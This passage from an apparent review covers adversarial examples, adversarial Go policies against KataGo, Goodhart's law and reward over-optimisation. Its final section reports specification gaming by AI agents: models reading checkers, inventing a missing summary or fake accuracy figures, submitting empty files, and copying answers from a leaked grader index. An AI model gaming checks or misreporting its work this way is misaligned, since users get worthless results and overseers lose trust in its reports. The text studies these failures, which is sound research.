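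In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the data. They defined a *feature* as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that E[y · f(x)] is positive, and robustly useful if this remains true after the worst allowed disturbance to the image. They proposed that photographs contain many features that are useful but not robust, such as faint patterns that are correlated with cats but that people never see. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses these patterns along with ears and tails, and an attacker can change them without changing anything a person would notice.

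Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network would put it in another category, chosen at random, and then changed the label to match. To a person, the new training set looked almost entirely mislabelled, with dogs marked as ships, for example. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The only useful information in its training set was in the slight alterations, so these must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs.

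They also did the reverse, building a training set that kept mainly the features a robust network relied on. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with some resistance to attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, and their network kept 42.2% accuracy under attack at an ε of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the original images. At 8/255, however, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, far below the 61.6% of a network trained specifically to resist attacks.

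Crawford and colleagues also found that some adversarial examples exploit features, which are patterns in the data that different networks learn, while others exploit "adversarial bugs", which are quirks of one network. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether examples that fooled the original also affected the copies. Those that did were probably exploiting shared features, and the rest were exploiting bugs. About 64% of successful attacks barely affected the copies at an ε of 1/255, but only 0.2% did at 8/255, which suggests that weak attacks often rely on bugs and stronger ones rely almost entirely on shared features.

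The two older explanations are more compatible than they first appear. Near-linearity explains how many negligible changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output, and shared features explain why the same altered image often fools separately trained networks. The proof about random networks shows that features cannot be the only cause, since those networks have learned nothing from data. Ilyas and colleagues themselves left room for other causes.

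Newer proposals explain adversarial examples by how networks represent concepts internally. Networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions to keep them apart, so the representations overlap and changing one disturbs others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that this overlap was enough to create adversarial examples in small artificial networks, and that it predicted which perturbations would fool the network. It is less clear whether the overlap matters as much in large networks.

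Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a category. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Real photographs of cats vary in only about 20 independent ways, but the images that an ordinary network confidently called cats varied in about 3,060. Most of these images look like noise to a person. Such a set fills nearly the whole space of possible images, so a small change can turn almost any picture into one the network would call a cat. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were harder to fool. This is consistent with large sets making networks easier to fool, but the causation could run the other way, since training a network to resist attacks may itself shrink the set.

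### Adversarial training, certificates and redundancy

The standard defence, *adversarial training*, reduces the worst-case risk directly. At each step, the training software searches for a disturbance that fools the current model, then adjusts the model to give the right answer despite it. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version to cut the error rate on their altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, as expected from the linear example, because random changes mostly cancel out.

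Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates this loss for 186 robust models from a public leaderboard, published between 2018 and 2024. On average, they were 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. Compared with the best ordinary model of any kind, they were 7.7 to 29.5 points less accurate, but part of that larger gap comes from differences in design and training data.

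The most robust CIFAR-10 model in that collection gets 93.6% of undisturbed images right, and 75.28% under attack at 8/255. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of undisturbed images right. The features hypothesis suggests that this gap arises because a robust model has to give up patterns that help predict the label. The trade-off is not inevitable, however. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple dataset on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, though only robust training finds such a classifier.

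Training on more data does not reliably make a model more robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. For CLIP, a widely used family of models, larger datasets brought little benefit unless the images were also carefully selected.

Even the figure of 75.28% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, as Salvatore and colleagues point out. Testers run a set of strong attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly, but a better attack might fool it on some of those too. A *certified* bound is a lower bound, based on a proof that no disturbance up to a certain size can change the model's answer.

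For the linear classifier, the proof takes one line. The absolute values of the weights sum to 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, so a disturbance can move the score by at most 100ε. A margin of 0.8 is therefore safe against every disturbance with ε below 0.008. Proofs for deep networks are harder. One common method, *randomised smoothing*, adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the network's most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, then no disturbance smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) in straight-line distance can change the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, the guaranteed distance is about 0.5. Because p is estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, the guarantee has a small, known chance of error. It also covers only the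 kind of disturbance in the proof, so a certificate for small pixel changes does not cover fog.

Redundancy is an older engineering remedy. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 100 and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. Neural networks' errors are often not independent. In the digit experiments, 40.9% of the altered images that Goodfellow and colleagues made using their adversarially trained network also fooled the ordinary network. The distinction Crawford and colleagues draw between bugs and features suggests that a second model should catch bugs, which are peculiar to one network, but miss attacks on features that both networks have learned from similar data. A different kind of sensor is probably a better backup than another copy of the same network.

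### Superhuman Go programs

The game of Go is a good test of whether these weaknesses disappear as systems become more skilled, because the best programs are far stronger than any person and train by playing against an opponent. Players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's groups by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest program available to the public, which learned by playing copies of itself. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo.

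An adversarial program trained to beat the Go program KataGo won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Its training used less than 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. The adversary loses even to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo leaves undefended until the adversary can capture it. Looking further ahead helped KataGo only somewhat, as it still lost 72% of games when it examined 10 million positions before each move. The same strategy also worked on other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

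Every move in these games was legal, so the inputs were valid but unusual. KataGo had presumably seen few such rings in self-play, so an obvious defence is to train it on more of them. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this and two other defences.

KataGo's developers had already added ring positions to its training. The updated program beat the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new one that won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched deeply. They then trained a defender and an attacker against each other in turn for nine rounds. The final defender did well against every earlier attacker, but a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute won 81% of games when the defender searched at a moderate, still superhuman depth. Switching to a different type of neural network did not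 remove the weakness either.

The defences made attacks less successful and increased the compute they required, especially against a deep search. But the final defender had spent 18% of its training games in each round facing an attacker that used rings, so it can't have failed simply because rings were new to it. It had learned to handle particular rings but not the general idea, which amateurs pick up easily. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spots, and training gives neither side an incentive to build the position that would expose them.

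## Why optimising a proxy goes wrong

KataGo lost those games even though its training rewarded winning, which was what its designers wanted. In a specification failure, the written objective R differs from the intended objective R*, so better training only makes the system better at the wrong task. R can leave out something the designers care about or reward something they do not want.

Omissions from the reward R cause side effects, such as the cleaning robot's broken vases. The robot gains nothing from breaking them, but moving carefully takes time that it could spend on the floors. Suppose it has ten hours, spends h of them on the floors and the rest on moving carefully, and the result is worth ln h + ln(10 − h) to its owner. The logarithms mean that each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. An even split is worth 3.2, but R counts only the floors, so training pushes h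 towards 10. The result is worth 2.2 at 9 hours and −2.3 at 9.99 hours, and its value keeps falling without limit as h approaches 10.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a general result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020). If extra effort brings diminishing returns and the things people value compete for resources, optimising a proxy that leaves out some of those things can make the true reward arbitrarily low.

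When a system games its objective, the unwanted behaviour earns the reward. A robot that covers a stain so that its camera can't see it scores well because of the cover. By contrast, a robot that breaks a vase because its objective doesn't mention the vase would have scored just as well without breaking it. A designer can sometimes fix an omission like this by adding a term to the objective, but gaming usually calls for a different measurement, since the existing one can be faked.

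### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Both flaws are examples of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. The paper's G (the goal) and M (the metric) correspond to R* and R.

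*Regressional Goodhart* occurs because anyone who selects for a noisy metric also selects for the noise. Suppose a firm's interview scores are the sum of ability and luck, which are independent, normally distributed and equally spread out. A candidate who scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point above average in ability. If G and the noise both have a mean of zero, the general rule is:

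E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

Any metric that isn't exact has this effect, but in this example it is fairly mild. A candidate who scores 4 is still a better choice than one who scores 2, so the firm is disappointed but not harmed.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimisation pushes the metric into a range where its relationship with the goal no longer holds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a model that learns to prefer longer answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer of x hundred words has quality x − x²/20. If all the training examples are under 100 words, the second term never exceeds 0.05, so a model that scores quality as x fits them very well. Real quality peaks at 5, for an answer of 1,000 words. At 3,000 words it has fallen to −15, while the learned score has risen to 30. Gao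 and colleagues had seen optimised models give very long answers when short ones would have been better.

In *causal Goodhart*, somebody acts on the metric, or on something that influences it, and breaks its connection with the goal. Pupils who do well in a test usually know the subject, so a school that admits pupils by score gets knowledgeable pupils. But a teacher who coaches exam technique raises scores without adding knowledge, and a teacher who alters the marks raises them more directly. This can also happen without deception, as when a planner has accurate wind measurements for a site but builds so many windmills there that they slow the wind.

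*Adversarial Goodhart* involves another party with different aims. The usual example, which may not be true, is that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and soon there were more cobras than before. Much like the breeders, a robot that covers a stain is rewarded according to a metric and has found a way to raise it that the designers did not consider.

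These mechanisms often occur together, and Manheim and Garrabrant stress that they matter more as the optimiser becomes more powerful.

### Why rare, large errors matter

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out how far a metric can be trusted under increasingly strict selection. Their model is

M = G + ξ

where ξ is the error in the metric. If ξ is independent of G and ε² = Var(ξ)/Var(G), the correlation between M and G over all the options is ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²). An optimiser, however, is interested only in the options with the highest scores. Let m_α be the score that a fraction α of the options reach. The correlation among those top options is:

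ρ_α = Cov(G, M | M ≥ m_α) / √( Var(G | M ≥ m_α) × Var(M | M ≥ m_α) )

With 1,000 job applicants and α = 0.01, ρ_α is the correlation between score and ability among the ten highest scorers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it *weak Goodhart* when ρ_α is near zero, so stricter selection is useless, and *strong Goodhart* when ρ_α is negative, so stricter selection does harm.

Which of these happens depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If both G and ξ are normal, very large errors are extremely rare, so the correlation falls towards zero very slowly and stays substantial as long as α is above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)).

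An exponential error has a somewhat heavier tail. If G is spread evenly between 0 and 1, every option needs a large error to qualify once the threshold is high enough. With an exponential distribution, the expected amount by which an error exceeds a given level is the same however high that level is. The margin by which a qualifying option clears the threshold therefore no longer depends on G, so the correlation between the two is exactly zero and raising the threshold further doesn't improve G.

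Under a power law, the probability density of an error of size x is proportional to x to the power −β, and huge errors are much more common. For β above 3 and a high enough threshold m, an option with goal value g that qualifies has an expected score of:

E[M | M ≥ m, G = g] = m + (m − g)/(β − 2)

If β is 3.5 and the threshold is 4, the best options (g = 1) that qualify have an average score of 6, while the worthless options (g = 0) that qualify average 6.7. The worthless options score higher because they need a larger error to qualify, and with power-law errors, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error tends to exceed it. Among options that qualify, a higher score therefore tends to indicate a lower g. As selection becomes stricter, G first rises and then falls until the chosen options are no better than a random draw.

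A heavy tail can also help if it belongs to the goal. When G and ξ both follow power laws and G has the heavier tail, an extreme score probably comes from an extremely good option, and ρ_α approaches 1.

For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rule of thumb that it can be counter-productive to select a smaller fraction than α = √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true goal. A correlation of 0.9 gives a limit of about 48%, so selecting much less than the top half could make things worse. A correlation of 0.99 gives a limit of 14%, and selecting only the top 1% without going below the limit requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

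These numbers are rough because the theorem behind them concerns very small errors and gives the threshold only up to a factor that depends on β. At a correlation of 0.9, the error varies almost half as much as the goal. The contrast between distributions is more informative. With normal errors and the same correlation of 0.99, the threshold exp(−1/(2ε²)) is about one option in 50 billion. A correlation measured on ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is safe to optimise.

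### When the error depends on the goal

Most of these results assume that the error ξ is independent of G. In practice the two are often related, for example if worthless plans are also the easiest to oversell. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of G, but has a heavier tail where G is lower. Optimising M then drives the expected value of G towards minus infinity.

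Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption in two further cases. When G and ξ are jointly normal with covariance c, and G varies more than ξ, the expected goal at a high threshold m is approximately:

E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2c)

For variances of 1 and 0.25, this is 0.80m if the error is independent, 0.68m if c = 0.4, and 1.33m if c = −0.4. The last figure is above m because, with a negative covariance, good options tend to score too low, so an option has to be better than its score to reach the threshold. In all three cases G grows without limit although its correlation with M approaches zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this *benign Goodhart*.

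In the other case, the goal G is exponentially distributed, and the error follows a power law and tends to be larger when G is smaller. Optimising M then drives G to its minimum, zero. G falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. This happens because, with a light tail, only a very small G is likely to produce a huge error. The dependence between goal and error can therefore matter as much as the weight of the tail.

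The 2025 paper also redefines "weak" to mean that the expected goal stays below its maximum, and "strong" to mean that it falls to its minimum. The table applies each paper's definitions to the main cases.

| Goal and error | What happens to G under stricter selection | 2024 name | 2025 name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | Keeps rising | Very weak | Benign |
| Uniform goal, exponential error | Levels off | Weak | Weak |
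| Uniform goal, power-law error | Rises, then falls to the average of a random draw | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential goal, power-law error that depends on it | Falls to its minimum | Not covered | Strong |

### Hackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues asked a stricter question: which proxies could never lead an optimiser astray, whatever path it took? Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its expected total under another. The two functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

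J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, a change from one policy to the other looks like an improvement under one function and a loss under the other.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided that the robot cleans each room completely or not at all. The omitted kitchen is worth only 1 point, which is never enough to reverse the proxy's ranking.

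But even this second proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time is worth 0.5 under both the proxy and the owner's reward function. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 0 under the proxy and 1 to the owner. The first policy therefore scores higher under the proxy, even though the owner prefers the second.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when all stochastic policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward rates all policies the same. This holds even if only policies that score nearly the maximum are considered. But if the set of policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies nearly always exist.

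Skalse and colleagues point out that a hackable proxy could mislead an optimiser but is far from guaranteed to. Their definition treats a proxy that falls while the true reward rises the same as one that rises while the true reward falls. A dishwashing robot's reward is therefore hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though nobody expects the robot to find that policy. The definition also counts a disagreement over a tiny difference in reward as much as one over a disaster. The theorem still rules out proving a system safe from the proxy alone. A proof of safety also needs limits on the policies the system can adopt or on how hard it optimises.

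### Measuring over-optimisation

A *reward model* learns from human judgements to score outputs, and its scores then serve as the written objective for another model. Chatbot developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the reward model to predict the choice. Researchers had often seen chatbots get worse when optimised too hard against a reward model, but measuring the effect was expensive because people had to keep judging the answers.

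Gao and colleagues produced the first careful measurements by replacing human labellers with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a language model against each proxy using reinforcement learning or *best-of-n*. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

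They measured how far the optimised policy π had moved from the initial policy π₀ using the *KL divergence*:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) ln( π(x) / π₀(x) )

The sum runs over possible outputs x. The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and large if π often gives outputs that π₀ almost never gives. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

With both methods the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

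Best-of-n: d × (A − B × d)

Reinforcement learning: d × (A − B × ln d)

A and B are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = A/(2B). With the invented values A = 1 and B = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and by d = 5 the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

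They interpret the two constants using Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law. Regressional Goodhart explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but with ordinary noise it could not make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall, and most of B, to extremal Goodhart, which could equally be described as a failure on unfamiliar inputs. Larger reward models had a smaller B. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model made little difference, but they tried only two sizes.

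The gold model makes the experiment affordable but also limits it. People sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to be what they want, and the experiment can't detect this because it treats the gold model's score as the truth. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model. Their own models couldn't do this, but language models have since become far more capable.

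Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the approach with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and studied how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their theory treats the value of each answer as a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With C comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain over the initial policy is limited to roughly:

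σ × √( 2 × min(K, ln C) )

The logarithm appears because comparisons can only help a system pick the best of the answers they cover, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly with more draws. A sensible limit on K therefore grows with ln C. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the range tested, would raise the theoretical limit by only about 40%.

In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the peak gold score did grow very slowly, and √(ln C) explained 95 to 99% of its variation. This is good evidence against growth in proportion to C or √C, but weaker evidence for √(ln C) specifically. For the smallest reward model, ln C fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the labels contained realistic noise. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a new one, and they left tests with human judges for future work.

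It is unclear whether greater capability makes this problem better or worse. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier findings that more capable agents often exploit faulty rewards more, but also that a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one under methods that train directly on preferences. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a grader that reasons at greater length is not necessarily harder to exploit.

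### Penalties for moving away from a baseline

To limit over-optimisation, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the system's KL divergence from a baseline policy that people already trust. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance from the baseline. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, making it settle sooner, though the researchers suspected that other training settings might give a different result.

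*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) finds that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a policy can earn an enormous proxy reward while barely differing from the baseline policy and being no more useful. It does this by behaving normally almost all the time and very occasionally producing an output with an extremely high score.

A policy can raise its average reward by at least 10 by producing outputs with a reward above 1,000 in 1% of cases, or above 1,000,000 in one case in 100,000. If the baseline policy exceeds a reward of t with probability t⁻³, which is a power law, the first method requires a KL divergence from the baseline of about 0.15 and the second only 0.0003. The more extreme the outputs, the smaller the divergence required. If the baseline's probability is instead e⁻ᵗ, which falls much faster, both methods require a divergence of about 10. A KL penalty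 then works as intended, because extreme outputs are so rare in the baseline that making them more likely requires a large divergence.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found rewards that looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous and they could not search every possible output. They also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty keeps increasing true value. Yet reward models like these do get over-optimised, and Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the errors depend on true value.

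Optimising a proxy can go wrong even when the proxy's error averages zero at every true value and has a light tail. In one example, true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the metric is exact except for options with a true value between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores come almost entirely from the options with errors, so however strict the selection, the winners have a true value of no more than about 1.

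Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but it can introduce a new specification failure. For instance, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to avoid a loss beyond the cap.

Another approach changes what the penalty measures. The usual penalty compares the actions that the trained policy and the baseline choose in each situation. But one different action, such as turning left at a door, can take a robot into a part of the building where the baseline never goes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, instead compares *occupancy*, which is how often each policy visits each combination of situation and action. It measures the difference with the χ² divergence, which grows very quickly when a policy often does things that the baseline rarely does. This penalty improved true reward in all the test environments, whereas the action-based penalty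 was hard to tune in some of them.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, went further and trained against the worst true reward that would still have a correlation of r with the proxy under the baseline policy. If both rewards are rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1 under the baseline, and the proxy to have a mean of 0, the improvement in true reward is at least:

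r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

Here P is the new policy's average proxy reward and χ² is its occupancy divergence from the baseline. With r = 0.8, P = 1 and χ² = 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the policy earns the same proxy reward but diverges further from the baseline, with χ² = 5, the guaranteed improvement falls to 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the true reward may have fallen.

This is one of the few remedies with a usable guarantee, but supplying r requires some knowledge of the true reward. The guarantee also no longer holds if the new policy does anything the baseline never does, because a correlation measured under the baseline gives no information about such behaviour. A system meant to discover new solutions will often have to do things the baseline never does.

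Aouad and colleagues also mention combining several reward models and making the scores deliberately pessimistic as remedies. Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of a 2023 paper that combined reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Combining models probably has the same weakness as using redundant image classifiers, since models trained on similar data tend to share errors.

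### How much optimisation is safe

Most of this theory doesn't distinguish a small loss from a disaster. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, measure a loss against two reference points. One is the value of the world if nobody deploys the system. The other is the value of a world unrelated to human preferences, with the benefits of past human effort gone. In a toy grid where these values are 7.8 and 0, a robot that breaks a vase might reduce the value to 7.7. A system that reduces it to 1 has undone most of what people had achieved.

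*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), examines how much information a designer would have to put into an objective to prevent a catastrophe. It considers a very capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. In the paper's example, an agent runs the software for a power grid and has to reduce outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The designers could forbid both tricks, but the agent would have many others.

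In the simplest version of their model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, independently of the rest, and the agent can reach only some outcomes. If an arbitrary outcome is safe with probability s, and the designers want a safe result with probability v, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about their preferences:

(1/p) × [ v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s)) ]

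Here p is the probability that a given outcome is reachable. The designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be reachable, so they have to provide for about 1/p possibilities.

For s = 0.01, v = 0.9 and p = one in a million, the formula gives about 5.5 million bits, which is less than a megabyte and easily manageable for a modern developer. The conclusion that a safe objective needs a prohibitive amount of information therefore depends on safe outcomes being far rarer than 1%. Marklund and colleagues think safe outcomes are that rare, and suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes. They also assume that knowing one outcome is safe reveals nothing about similar ones. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but still treat the groups as independent. A reward model, however, is useful because it generalises from the examples it has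 seen.

They also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even if an objective can contain only a little information, some objective, optimised to some limited degree, does better than the best policy chosen with no information. This agrees with the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. The proof does not show where to stop optimising, and Gao and colleagues could locate the peak only because they had a gold model.

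## Specification gaming in today's AI agents

People who use AI agents rarely have a gold model. They often rely on a short program that checks whether the work looks complete, and an agent can sometimes pass this check without doing the work.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave agents a folder of three tasks and asked them to save the answers in a results file, which the user would later check with a program. One task was to summarise an article that was missing. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed this and read the checker's code, which tested only whether each task had an answer in the right format, so skipping the task would have failed the check. The model then made up a summary, which scored as well as a real one would have.

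Here the written objective R was a complete file in the right format, while the intended objective R* was a set of true answers with a warning about anything missing.

### Gaming in training and in deployment

Claude's training was already over, so the checker's verdict had no effect on it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues therefore distinguish this kind of gaming from reward hacking during training, when an exploit earns reward and so becomes more likely. In deployment, they count an action as gaming if it scores highly under some evaluation but the model's developers or users did not intend it. The two are connected because habits reinforced in training can persist afterwards. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to write code that works only for particular test cases, which the company traced partly to rewards for such code in training.

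The study covers eight settings, counting the easy and hard programming problems separately.

| Setting | Opportunity for gaming |
|---|---|
| Data entry | Invent an answer to a task whose file is empty |
| Customer service | Withhold the link for rating the service from hostile customers |
| Email assistant | Hide an email that recommends a better email assistant |
| Sales | Reach a quota by logging invalid sales, such as a colleague's |
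| Programming, easy and hard | Pass every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
| Multiple choice, wrong answer | Pick a wrong answer that, according to the prompt, will score highly |
| Multiple choice, bad action | Pick a misaligned action that carries a high reward |

An agent might leave out the rating link for innocent reasons, so the researchers measured only how much more often it omitted the link with a hostile customer than with a friendly one. They made a similar comparison in the email setting, where the baseline was a message that recommended a new Slack assistant.

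Every frontier model tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Newer models have replaced these, so the ranking is now less useful than the findings about what causes gaming.

The main cause they identified is *reasoning training*, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for solving problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, after working through them at length. They compared four pairs of open models from before and after this training. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from the output of other reasoning models.

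The rate rose by an average of 301% in the programming and data-entry settings, compared with 43% in the others, as one would expect if models learn to game the kinds of task they train on. But some of the increase is probably due to greater competence, because before reasoning training the models often made too little progress in complicated settings such as data entry to game them.

Giving a model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning, so deliberate planning cannot be the whole explanation.

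### Flawed graders and leaky environments

An honest agent could not get full marks in several of those settings. By contrast, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks they could complete honestly, such as preparing data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Two of the recorded episodes show rather different faults.

In the first, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. Searching the log takes about eight commands, but o3 listed the contents of the task folder, found an index that the grader used, and copied the answers from it in two commands. In the second, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small statistical model and report its accuracy. It read the submission checker, which tested only that the report contained numbers and that a model file existed. It then invented plausible numbers and submitted an empty file.

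In the first episode, the environment leaked information. The grader was right to accept o3's answers, and a stricter one would have accepted them too, so the designers had to remove the index. After that, o3 solved the task honestly. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this kind of leak *solution contamination*, in which an agent solves a test with information it was not supposed to have and would not have in the realistic situation. In the second episode, the reward was flawed because the checker gave credit for false results. A leak mainly damages the test, by making the agent look more capable than it is, while a flawed reward can leave a user with worthless work.

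Exploit rates ranged from zero, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. V3's later training relied mostly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero's relied on reinforcement learning. The comparison supports the finding about reasoning training, although their later training also differed in other ways.

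Differences among the lowest rates mean little. Each family of tasks had ten instances of six steps, so a single exploit should produce a rate above 1%. Some published family rates are 0.3% or 0.4%, which cannot come from simply counting exploits in a sample that size.

Models also took more shortcuts when honest work became harder. Thaman made versions of the tasks with more data, tighter limits and extra distractions, but left the possible exploits unchanged. The median honest solution grew from 12 commands to 23. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be chance. When Thaman joined tasks into chains, exploits increased sharply at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent could not check. A low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that the rate will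 be low on long, difficult ones.

Other researchers make honest success impossible, so that any pass counts as an exploit. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) does this with programming tests that contradict the task description. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, cite cheating rates of up to 76% on it. This design needs no judge, but a pass shows only that the agent followed the tests instead of the description, and some agents may have thought the tests were what the user wanted. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants a recognisable exploit in each task, so detection is still automatic.

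### How cheating emerges and spreads

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not determine whether models had learned particular exploits in training or just a style of reasoning that leads to them, because companies do not publish their training environments. Khalifa and colleagues built their own small environment to study this. The agent receives a few numbers and must combine them, using each once, to reach a target. It can edit both the file that holds the puzzle and the file that holds the test.

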